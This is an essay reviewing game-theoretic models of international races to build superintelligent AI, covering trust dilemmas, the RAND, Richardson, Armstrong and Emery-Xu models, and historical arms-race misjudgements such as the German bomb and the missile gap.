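Even in a trust dilemma, each side has to know what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare, even though arms are so expensive, because an inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its word but not so much that it exposes the state to attack. Inspections work best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones and when it isn't closely integrated into the rest of the economy.

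AI in general fails on both counts. Katzke and Futerman argue that an ASI project would pass, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on a system that didn't exist. Their argument looks less convincing now than it did in 2024, because American companies are already building enormous data centres to sell ordinary AI services, and a satellite photograph doesn't show whether a building is serving customers or training a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could train across many sites or with much less computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect algorithms and chips to keep improving until developers can push past today's frontier without giant data centres. Any agreement that relied on spotting those data centres would then stop working.

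### Other ways to draw the game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose between a steady pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. The report defines AGI as a sharp break from existing AI, so it plays much the same part as ASI does in the racing argument. The winner gets *A* and the other country gets a smaller payoff, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either country speeds up, both lose *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe.

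A country that speeds up alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a trust dilemma (the report calls it a coordination game) if the loss is larger. Suppose that winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that stays slow alone has a 20 percent chance of winning. The gain from speeding up is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. If the loss from catastrophe is 10, both countries should speed up. If it is 40, both would do better to stay slow, provided each is at least 60 percent sure that the other will too. That threshold is the gain divided by the loss, or 24/40. For it to be as low as the 1/9 in the Manhattan Trap, the loss would have to be nine times the gain.

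Despite what its title suggests, the RAND report's mathematics is consistent with Katzke and Futerman's main point that states hold back only if their fear of catastrophe is larger than the lure of winning. The two differ in what restraint means. In RAND's model somebody always builds AGI and restraint only makes it safer, whereas restraint in the Manhattan Trap means that nobody builds ASI, so the prize that tempts each side to cheat never appears. A government that regards ASI as inevitable has ruled out this second kind of restraint, however dangerous it thinks ASI is.

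Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again each year until one of them succeeds, which makes beliefs about timing matter too. In the case above, where the gain is 24 and the cost is 10, a single round favours speeding up by 14. The countries can still hold back if the steady pace brings enough extra benefit in the meantime. If they think AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in any given year, that benefit has to be worth more than 14 a year. If they think the chance is 10 percent, about 1.6 is enough. The steady pace may not bring any such benefit, because companies that move fast usually earn more. But countries can also threaten to race forever if the other side cheats once, which makes restraint easier to sustain as long as AGI seems far away and cheating is visible. Governments that expect AGI next year have little to lose from such a threat. A later RAND paper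 by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that dangers that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and change one payoff at a time. Although they write about AGI, their argument covers any AI powerful enough to give a decisive advantage.

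| What the payoffs take into account | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

"The Manhattan Trap" warns against relying on the exact numbers, and its argument depends only on their order. Even so, the table shows how much each claim contributes. Making a mutual race more dangerous doesn't change the game, because racing is still better whatever the rival does. Doubting the prize lowers the payoff from racing alone to that of mutual restraint, but a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. The game becomes a trust dilemma only in the last row, where holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than one-third likely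 to do the same.

"The Manhattan Trap" therefore rests its case on what cooperation can deliver, such as shared safety research, inspections and penalties for cheating. Restraint without an agreement looks weak on these numbers. The paper lowers the payoff for a mutual race because of the danger, but not the payoff for a lone racer, who can also lose control. Lowering both by the same amount, as RAND's model does, would have made restraint look stronger, and the trust dilemma would have appeared one row earlier.

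"The Manhattan Trap" also questions whether any single step in AI capability would bring dominance. A state with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with today's AI, but not one whose AI was only slightly behind, and a rival could stay that close by stealing the leader's model. Self-improving AI might still open a wide gap within months, but loss of control is most likely in that case.

### Why a state that wants to survive might build anyway

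Katzke and Futerman give another example that seems to count against their argument. The United States is about to build ASI. It estimates a 90 percent chance of controlling the result and a 10 percent chance of losing control, which would threaten human survival. If it doesn't build, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will. China would then either lose control itself or have the United States at its mercy, and an American government that cares only about the survival of the state considers these equally bad. It faces a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome if it builds and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't, so it builds.

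The result depends on treating Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad. If China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, a government that thought extinction was more than two and a quarter times as bad as domination should hold back. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of this view during the Second World War, when scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

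The example leaves out parts of the paper's argument that might lead even a government that cared only about its own survival to hold back. If building also carried a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be about 24 percent, more than the risk of waiting. The example also treats China's 20 percent as fixed, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state is less likely to race if its rival doesn't. American restraint would be the safer choice if it brought China's figure below 10 percent. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they don't think any real rival is like that.

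The example answers the political scientist Nathan Sears, who saw a contradiction in realist theory. No state can outlive humanity, so a threat to humanity threatens every state. States that put survival first ought to remove such threats, yet they have lived with nuclear weapons for decades. Katzke and Futerman reply that there is no contradiction, because a state may think that removing a threat to everyone would expose it to a more likely threat from its enemies.

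In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall and his co-authors build on Sears's work. "Macrosecuritisation" means treating something as a threat to all humanity that calls for extraordinary measures. In a summary of the article, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall says that people disagreed about whether the atomic bomb was that kind of threat when it was new, and that the same may be true of AI. He and his co-authors add that many years without a nuclear war have led governments to act as if deterrence will always work, though it is almost certain to fail eventually. They fear that early success in controlling AGI could make people complacent in the same way.

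Other scholars put more weight on how states see themselves. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* examines the talks on international control of atomic energy in the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. It finds that policymakers tended to treat both threats as dangers humanity could live with indefinitely, partly because the more ambitious remedies challenged the system of sovereign states. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) argues that nuclear deterrence has become a routine, and that the routine itself gives states a sense of security.

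This history is a problem for the Manhattan Trap. Officials in the late 1940s had seen what the bomb did to two cities, and they still failed to agree on international control. Governments may well learn what ASI could do and then give loss of control much less weight than Katzke and Futerman assume. In RAND's terms, they would be using too small a value for *c*, and would think they were in a prisoner's dilemma when they were in a trust dilemma. The superpowers did later agree to limit their nuclear arsenals, but only after building them, and a state that builds ASI may not get the chance to negotiate afterwards.

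### One mistaken government is enough

In all these games, both sides see the same payoffs. Abraham and colleagues state this assumption and list differing perceptions among the limits of their model. Suppose that in the trust dilemma, racing alone is really worth 2, but the American government believes it's worth 12. It then races, whatever it expects China to do. China knows the true payoffs and would have preferred mutual restraint, but once it sees the United States racing, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races too. The American mistake leaves each country 9 worse off than mutual restraint would have.

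With these payoffs, China should race as soon as it thinks there is more than an eight-in-nine chance that the United States will, even if it hasn't seen a race begin. The American government could therefore be perfectly well informed and still set off a race by sounding as if it believed in an easy victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who judged in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The case against racing requires each government to be informed, to know that the other is informed, and to expect the other to act accordingly. Katzke and Futerman come close to saying so when they argue that two states could trust each other if each showed that it was reliably rational.

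The danger grows with the number of countries or companies able to build ASI. Rendall and colleagues call this a "unilateralist's curse", because if any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides for all of them. They argue that a single state could also reduce the danger. If it learned how to keep ASI under control, it could share the method with everyone, and would have reason to, because no state gains when its rival loses control. The United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

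Ignorance on both sides offers less protection than it seems to, because governments and companies want AI for profit, economic growth and ordinary weapons even without a motive to race for ASI. Katzke and Futerman describe the mainstream American policy of 2024 as keeping a general technological lead over China, which is different from racing to ASI. If that kind of competition advanced AI far enough, a country could end up with ASI without any government having decided to build it. Ignorance does prevent the extreme form of the race, in which a state puts everything into ASI because it believes that coming second would be fatal.

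It also removes only some of the dangers, since a government can lose control of a system it doesn't understand. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss ASI as science fiction. They note that this could make a preventive attack less likely but could also lead the same policymakers to overlook the risk of rogue AI.

A half-informed government may be the most dangerous kind. A government that believes in the military prize but not in the risk of losing control will value racing alone at something like 12, and will race. One that believes in the risk but not the prize would hold back even if its rival didn't. Katzke and Futerman's argument covers neither case, because they assume a state is either aware of ASI or not. Yet officials could easily learn about the prize first, since supporters of racing have most reason to tell them about that part. If so, becoming better informed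 could turn ordinary competition into a race, even though Katzke and Futerman expect fully informed states not to race.

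## Models of races with ignorant, mistaken and informed states

In the games of the previous section, each government compares racing with holding back before it chooses. Governments in other models of races reason less or know less. In the oldest, states react to each other without thinking, and in later ones they copy whoever is doing well or calculate with partial knowledge of their rivals. This section takes the models in that order to examine how much a state must understand before it can race, and whether more understanding would make the race safer.

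### Reacting without thinking

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race, which Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews, gives two states arms levels *x* and *y* that change over time like this:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

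The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, *a* and *b* measure how much of a burden each side's own arms are, and *g* and *h* represent fixed grievances. Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

If the burden and the grievance are 1 for both sides, and both react with the same strength *k* below 1, arms stop growing at a level of 1/(1 − *k*). Each side settles at 2 if *k* is 0.5, and at 10 if it is 0.9. If *k* is 1.1, they cannot settle at any level above zero, so both keep arming, faster and faster. A small increase in how strongly they react turns an expensive standoff into a runaway race, although neither side has a new grievance or a plan to win. In general, the race runs away when the product of the two sides' reaction strengths, *k* times *l*, is greater than the product of their burdens,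 *a* times *b*.

Even friendly states can end up racing. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) pointed out that *g* and *h* can be negative, meaning that the two sides are content with their relations. If both are −1 and *k* is 1.1, the states will disarm if each starts with less than 10 and race without limit if each starts with more. Richardson thought Europe had passed a similar threshold before 1914. According to Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016), he estimated that goodwill between the two alliances would have offset £194 million of defence spending, and in 1909 they spent £199 million.

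Richardson called this way of treating nations a caricature, and there is little evidence for it. Smith reports that few pairs of countries have followed stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Rising spending on both sides doesn't prove that either is reacting to the other, since each could be responding to its own arms industry or to a third country. Similarly, American and Chinese companies could both be building data centres because customers want AI, and a chart of their spending would still look like an arms race. Richardson's model shows that a race can happen without calculation, but it can't show that a particular race happened that way.

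### Copying whoever does well

Evolutionary models assume slightly more. Their actors notice who is earning the most and tend to copy them, much as Waltz thought states copy successful rivals, rather than working out the best move. The computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors have applied this idea to AI in a series of papers beginning with *To regulate or not* (2019). Two developers race, and in each round they either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Ignoring them is faster but risks losing everything.

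A follow-up, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), works out when copying leads to bad outcomes. Suppose cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60 percent chance of losing everything, and ignore small earnings along the way. If everyone is safe, each developer wins half its races and so earns an average of 0.5 of a prize in the time a safe race takes. If everyone cuts corners, races finish 1.5 times as fast, but winners keep their prize only 40 percent of the time. Each developer then averages 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.3 of a prize, in the same time, so everyone would be better off being safe.

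But a corner-cutter who meets a safe rival always wins and earns 0.6, while the safe rival gets nothing. In a population divided evenly between the two types, corner-cutters average 0.45 and safe developers 0.25, so safe developers copy the corner-cutters until almost everyone cuts corners. At this speed, this happens whenever the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, developers as a group do better by cutting corners, if we ignore the harm to everyone else. Above it, copying favours safe development.

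Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 people online and matched them in pairs, with each participant playing a company. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, but could then lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this loss rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

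The main predictions failed. People didn't play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. When Fernández Domingos and Han explored the data further, they found that people tended to follow their opponent. In a level race, a participant who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe if the opponent had just played unsafe rather than safe.

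The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. Both findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment, since the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas a loss of control over ASI would harm both sides. Still, the result on copying fits Richardson's picture of rivals who react more to each other than to the size of the danger. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models playing the same game followed more extreme policies than people did, which would matter if governments took advice from such models.

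### When knowing more is dangerous

The next models assume that states act rationally, and differ in what the states know about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a known maximum, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

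A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It is 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know everything. The averages hide large differences between one race and another, which follow from the formulas for each team's choice:

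| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 80% | 90% |

A strong team that knows only its own capability expects to win, so it can be careful. If it learns that a rival is close behind, it has to drop almost all its precautions to stay ahead. Learning that the rival is far behind lets it take every precaution. With these settings, the harm from discovering close rivals outweighs the benefit from discovering distant ones.

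More information doesn't always raise the risk, even in this model. If the enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, so that shortcuts count for more than skill, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when both teams know everything. Total ignorance is still the safest, at 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to total ignorance, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Governments may be in a similar position with ASI today, since they can count their own chips but nobody knows how many ASI would take.

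### When small leads decide the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the higher score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of the set-up but add luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. State *i* has capability *x*<sub>i</sub> and safety level *s*<sub>i</sub>, and its performance is *k*<sub>i</sub> = *x*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>i</sub>. Its chance of winning is

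Pr(*i* wins) = e<sup>*mk*<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*mk*<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>*mk*<sub>j</sub></sup>)

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is zero, the winner is a matter of pure luck. When *m* is very large, the smallest lead is enough. With *η* for enmity, state *i*'s expected payoff is

*u*<sub>i</sub> = *s*<sub>i</sub> × Pr(*i* wins) + (1 − *η*) × *s*<sub>j</sub> × Pr(*j* wins)

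The first part is the chance that state *i* wins and avoids a disaster. The second is the chance that the rival does so, multiplied by what that outcome is worth to state *i*.

The simplest case is two equally capable states that know they are equal. Each has an even chance of winning. If one of them raises its safety level slightly, it gains half of that increase, because it will win half the time and its technology will then be safer. But its chance of winning falls by *m*/4 times the increase, and each lost chance of winning costs it *ηs*, the difference between a safe victory of its own and one by its rival. The gain and the loss balance when 1/2 = *mηs*/4, which gives

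*s* = 2/(*mη*)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. The paper doesn't print this formula, but the formula agrees with the paper's result for extreme decisiveness, where equal states drop their safety to zero. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
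| 4 | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 78% |

The states in the last row have the same abilities and rivalry as those in the first, but a shortcut now does much more to help a state win. Since both take it, neither gets ahead, and each still has an even chance of winning a much more dangerous technology.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then compare three kinds of race. With no information, a state doesn't know even its own capability, so all states choose the same level of safety. With private information, a state knows its own capability but not its rival's, and more capable states choose more safety. With public information, each state knows both capabilities, and its choice depends on the gap between them. As in the earlier model, no information is always at least as safe as private information. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information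 until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

This happens because luck weakens the bad effect of public information faster than the good one. The two strong teams from the earlier table, at 1.8 and 1.7 with enmity still at 1, face a 90 percent risk of disaster if they know how close they are and the higher score always wins. At a decisiveness of 4 the risk is about 50 percent, and at 2 it nearly disappears, because cutting corners then hardly improves a state's chances.

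Luck doesn't make the race nearly as much safer when capabilities are secret. Strong states are already fairly careful because they expect to win. Weak states keep taking risks because they can't tell how far behind they are, and they win more often when luck plays a larger role. Many of them would stop if they knew how far behind they were. Openness about capabilities is therefore worthwhile when luck matters, but dangerous when a small lead decides the race.

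Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should be open about their capabilities early in a race, when progress is uncertain, and more secretive near the end. States would find this advice hard to follow because they would need to know when the race had become decisive. An AI race could suddenly become more decisive if systems began to improve themselves, and two governments might disagree about whether that had started.

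The public case may also be impossible to reach. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could publish everything they had and still disagree about who was ahead. Some of the benefit of openness would then be lost, since a state that was far behind might not believe that it was.

The race in this model becomes more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by testing its own version before the race ends. Each state's precautions then partly benefit its rival, so both take fewer. The loser also tends to be the less capable state, which has more reason to take risks. The danger also rises if one government cares less about a disaster than the other, because it takes fewer precautions and the more careful government cuts its own to keep up.

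### Rivals who are slightly behind

In the last two models, each side makes one choice and the race is over. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race that unfolds over time. In each period, a state can use the technology now or wait until it understands it better. If it uses the technology now, it can pick a powerful version or a weaker one that it knows to be safer. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so a state that is behind may catch up.

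A close race is no longer always the most dangerous kind. If enmity is moderate, or the state behind has little hope of winning, the risk is lower when one side is clearly ahead. But if enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it may see a reckless attempt as its only chance. The risk then falls if it catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting a corner of the course. A country trying to hold back a capable and hostile rival might therefore leave it just far enough behind to take the gamble.

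They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. A state that was waiting because the most powerful version was too dangerous may decide to use it once the danger has fallen a little. Past a certain point, further safety improvements reduce the total risk, and that point comes sooner when enmity is high. Rendall and colleagues' suggestion that a state share any method of controlling ASI would work best if the method were close to complete, since a partial solution might persuade a cautious rival to go ahead.

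A state that is ahead might instead offer its rival benefits for not racing, but the rival may doubt that the benefits will continue. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The laggard can start racing again if the leader breaks its word, so the leader's promise doesn't rest on trust alone, and neither side needs perfect monitoring. When being first is very valuable, however, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The states' knowledge of the gap therefore also matters here, since they would have to judge whether it was in the right range.

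### States that are wrong about the race

In all these models, the states that calculate understand the game they are playing. A state with private information is uncertain about its rival's capability but not mistaken, because it knows the range of possibilities and how likely each one is. Real governments also make mistakes, and researchers can use the models to see how much harm these might do.

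A state may misjudge its rival's capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a capability of 1.8 would choose full safety if it knew that its rival was at 0.4. If it were wrongly certain that the rival was at 1.7, it would choose a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk of disaster would be 90 percent instead of zero. The United States similarly overestimated Soviet missile capability in the late 1950s.

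Governments can also be wrong about how decisive the race is. Two equal states with an enmity of 1 would take no risk if they knew that the race's decisiveness was 2. If both wrongly believed that it was 10, they would accept an 80 percent chance of disaster, and each would still have the same even chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can be dangerous.

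In these models, believing that ASI would bring a decisive military advantage raises a state's enmity, because enmity includes the harm the state expects to suffer if its rival wins. At a decisiveness of 4, two equal states accept a 50 percent risk of disaster if their enmity is 1, but no risk if it is 0.5. If ASI wouldn't bring that advantage, states that believe it would are risking disaster to avoid a defeat that would be less harmful than they expect.

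Leaders may also be wrong about the danger itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that every state knows exactly how much risk it takes by cutting corners. The danger is more central in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two states choosing between pausing work on ASI and racing. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the ASI. The states' choices depend mainly on how bad they think losing control would be compared with how good winning would be.

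Their formulas give two thresholds for a race between equals in which the winner takes everything and luck plays only a small part. Both states can pause together if they consider losing control at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and below that ratio they race. A state will pause even while its rival races only if the ratio is at least about 8.9. Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma. If the states are twice as uncertain about what it takes to build ASI, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, which again suggests that ignorance about the technology can favour restraint.

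Roussel and colleagues do not model states with different beliefs about the danger, which they leave to future work, but their thresholds suggest that one state's mistake could lead both to race. If losing control is actually 5 times as bad as winning is good, two states that knew this could agree to pause. But if one of them thought losing control was only as bad as winning is good, it would race whatever the other did. The better-informed state would then race too, because it would pause alone only if losing control were at least 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

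A state frightened enough to pause anyway would achieve little. Its reckless rival would win about 82 percent of the time, so the chance of losing control would drop only from 15 percent to about 12 percent. On these numbers, correcting the rival's mistake would be far more useful than setting it a good example. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control. But their evidence is mostly opinion polls, open letters, and the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024, which don't show how a president would weigh the danger against losing to China.

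*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) offers a bleaker model of a race already under way, which suggests that greater fear might not help. The paper is about AGI, but it assumes that AGI would give its owner the dominance that ASI would give in the racing argument. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying the system costs 10, and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. An unsafe system would cost each side 500. The state that deploys first can expect 80 − 100 − 10, or −30. The state that waits gets no prize but faces the same risk of disaster, so it can expect −100. Each state would therefore rather deploy first than second, even though both would be better off if neither deployed.

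If the disaster were ten times as bad, the first state could expect −930 and the second −1,000. The gap would still be 70, because the disaster harms both equally. Each state may therefore understand the danger perfectly and deploy anyway. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related result for companies: if the market is large enough, they race for AGI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

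The cancellation assumes that a state gains no safety by waiting, because its rival will deploy in its place with the same chance of disaster. If waiting could lead the rival to wait as well, the size of the disaster would matter again, as it does in the trust dilemma. Which situation a state thinks it is in depends on whether it believes its rival will deploy even if it waits. Tan presents the model as a description of the end of a race, when restraint has already failed, so the model is a better argument for avoiding the race than for thinking it unavoidable.

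Tan also allows for each side to believe that its own system would be safer than its rival's, a mistake that seems especially likely. If each state in the example thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the other's only 60 percent, waiting looks worth −200 instead of −100, so the advantage of going first grows from 70 to 170. With the larger disaster, it grows to 1,070. Fear of a disaster no longer cancels out, so it makes both sides hurry, and the side that fears disaster most has the strongest reason to deploy.

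The two governments can't both be right about whose system is safer. They might learn the truth by comparing their methods and test results, rather than how powerful their systems are. If they found they were equally careful, the extra reason to rush would disappear, but the original advantage of 70 would remain. If one side was more careless, the comparison would confirm the other's fears, and the safer state would have to help its rival improve or find a way to stop it.

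## Three past races run on wrong information: the German bomb, the missile gap and Soviet biological weapons

In the 1940s and again in the 1950s, the United States raced to build a weapon because it thought a totalitarian enemy was ahead. Both times, the enemy had decided not to race, or soon would. Haydn Belfield tells these stories in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) through the physicist Leo Szilárd, who pressed for the atomic bomb, and Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND during the "missile gap". Belfield suggests that the Soviet Union made the same mistake with its biological weapons programme in the 1970s.

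Later in 2022, Belfield and Christian Ruhl used the American cases to warn officials in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. They want governments to find out what a rival is doing before sprinting for a new weapon, though they don't think every such sprint is a mistake. They also want governments to avoid what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up "poorly matched" to a state's security environment. Such a mismatch can arise because officials decide badly with good enough information or because sensible officials have bad information, and better spying would help only with the second problem.

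### The German bomb

Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years, until developments in Germany changed his mind. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists, so Szilárd and his colleagues assumed that it had a head start. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible, and hinted that Germany was working on one. Part of their evidence was that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. This was ambiguous in the way Jervis describes, since a country hoarding raw materials before a war might have done the same.

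Roosevelt approved a full programme in October 1941, and in its peak year the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP. Hitler decided against a comparable effort in June 1942. Belfield gives three reasons. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of workers and raw materials. And Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't set the atmosphere on fire.

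American physicists had the same fear. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. He privately urged the government to delay the project until the team had done more calculations and tests, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The government went ahead with the project while Hans Bethe and others did the calculations. They found that the burning air would lose heat faster than the reaction could produce it. Teller and some others stayed worried until after the first test, in July 1945. He and two colleagues still recommended more work on the problem in their full written account, dated August 1946, a year after Hiroshima.

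The calculation was right, so nobody ignored a real catastrophe in order to win. But the physicists who checked the danger were also building the bomb, and for most of that time they believed delay would help Hitler. By the time of the test, Germany had surrendered and no rival was close to a bomb.

The Americans had known for months that Germany wasn't close. In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had helped set up a unit called Alsos to follow the Allied armies and find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg and read the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't about to have one. In April 1945 Alsos found the last German experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch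 in southern Germany.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, heard in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb and asked to leave. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why, but a reader of Belfield's essay points out that the others had access to the same information. By then more than 100,000 people were working on the project, and the war with Japan gave it a new purpose. In July 1945 Szilárd and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking that the bomb be used against Japan only as a last resort. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept it from President Truman.

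In 1947 Einstein told *Newsweek* that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". Emery-Xu and colleagues say he wrote this to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt had died in April 1945.

The 1941 decision to pursue the bomb passes Mearsheimer and Rosato's test of a credible theory and open debate, at least among the few people who knew about it. The physics was sound, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a disaster. Belfield and Ruhl agree that the scientists were right to push for the bomb in 1942, given what they knew. The decision to continue after November 1944 is harder to judge, because it is not clear that anyone made it. Officials debated how to use the bomb against Japan, but there is little sign that anyone in power reconsidered whether to finish it once the original reason had gone. Rotblat's treatment also falls well short of open debate.

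Belfield thinks the American sprint may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade, though this is a guess, because nobody can know what Washington would have spent on the bomb in peacetime. He also argues that the Soviet Union could test its own bomb as early as August 1949 only because its spies had stolen so much from the Manhattan Project. If so, the race against Germany helped create a nuclear rival.

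### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October. A month later the Gaither committee, which advised President Eisenhower on nuclear defence, warned that the United States was falling behind. The United States depended on bombers, and a few hundred Soviet missiles might destroy them before they took off. The Soviet Union could then attack, or threaten to, without fearing much retaliation. Ellsberg and another young analyst at RAND didn't join its generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live to collect it.

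Several forecasts gave a figure of 500 Soviet missiles. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces it to December 1957, when all the intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* attributes the figure to the Air Force and gives the CIA's figure for 1960 as 100. In February 1960 the Air Force forecast 500 again, this time for mid-1962.

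By 1960 the agencies openly disagreed. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published two of that year's joint estimates, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* and *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. Together with the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), they contain these forecasts of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers:

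| Forecast made in | For | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 |

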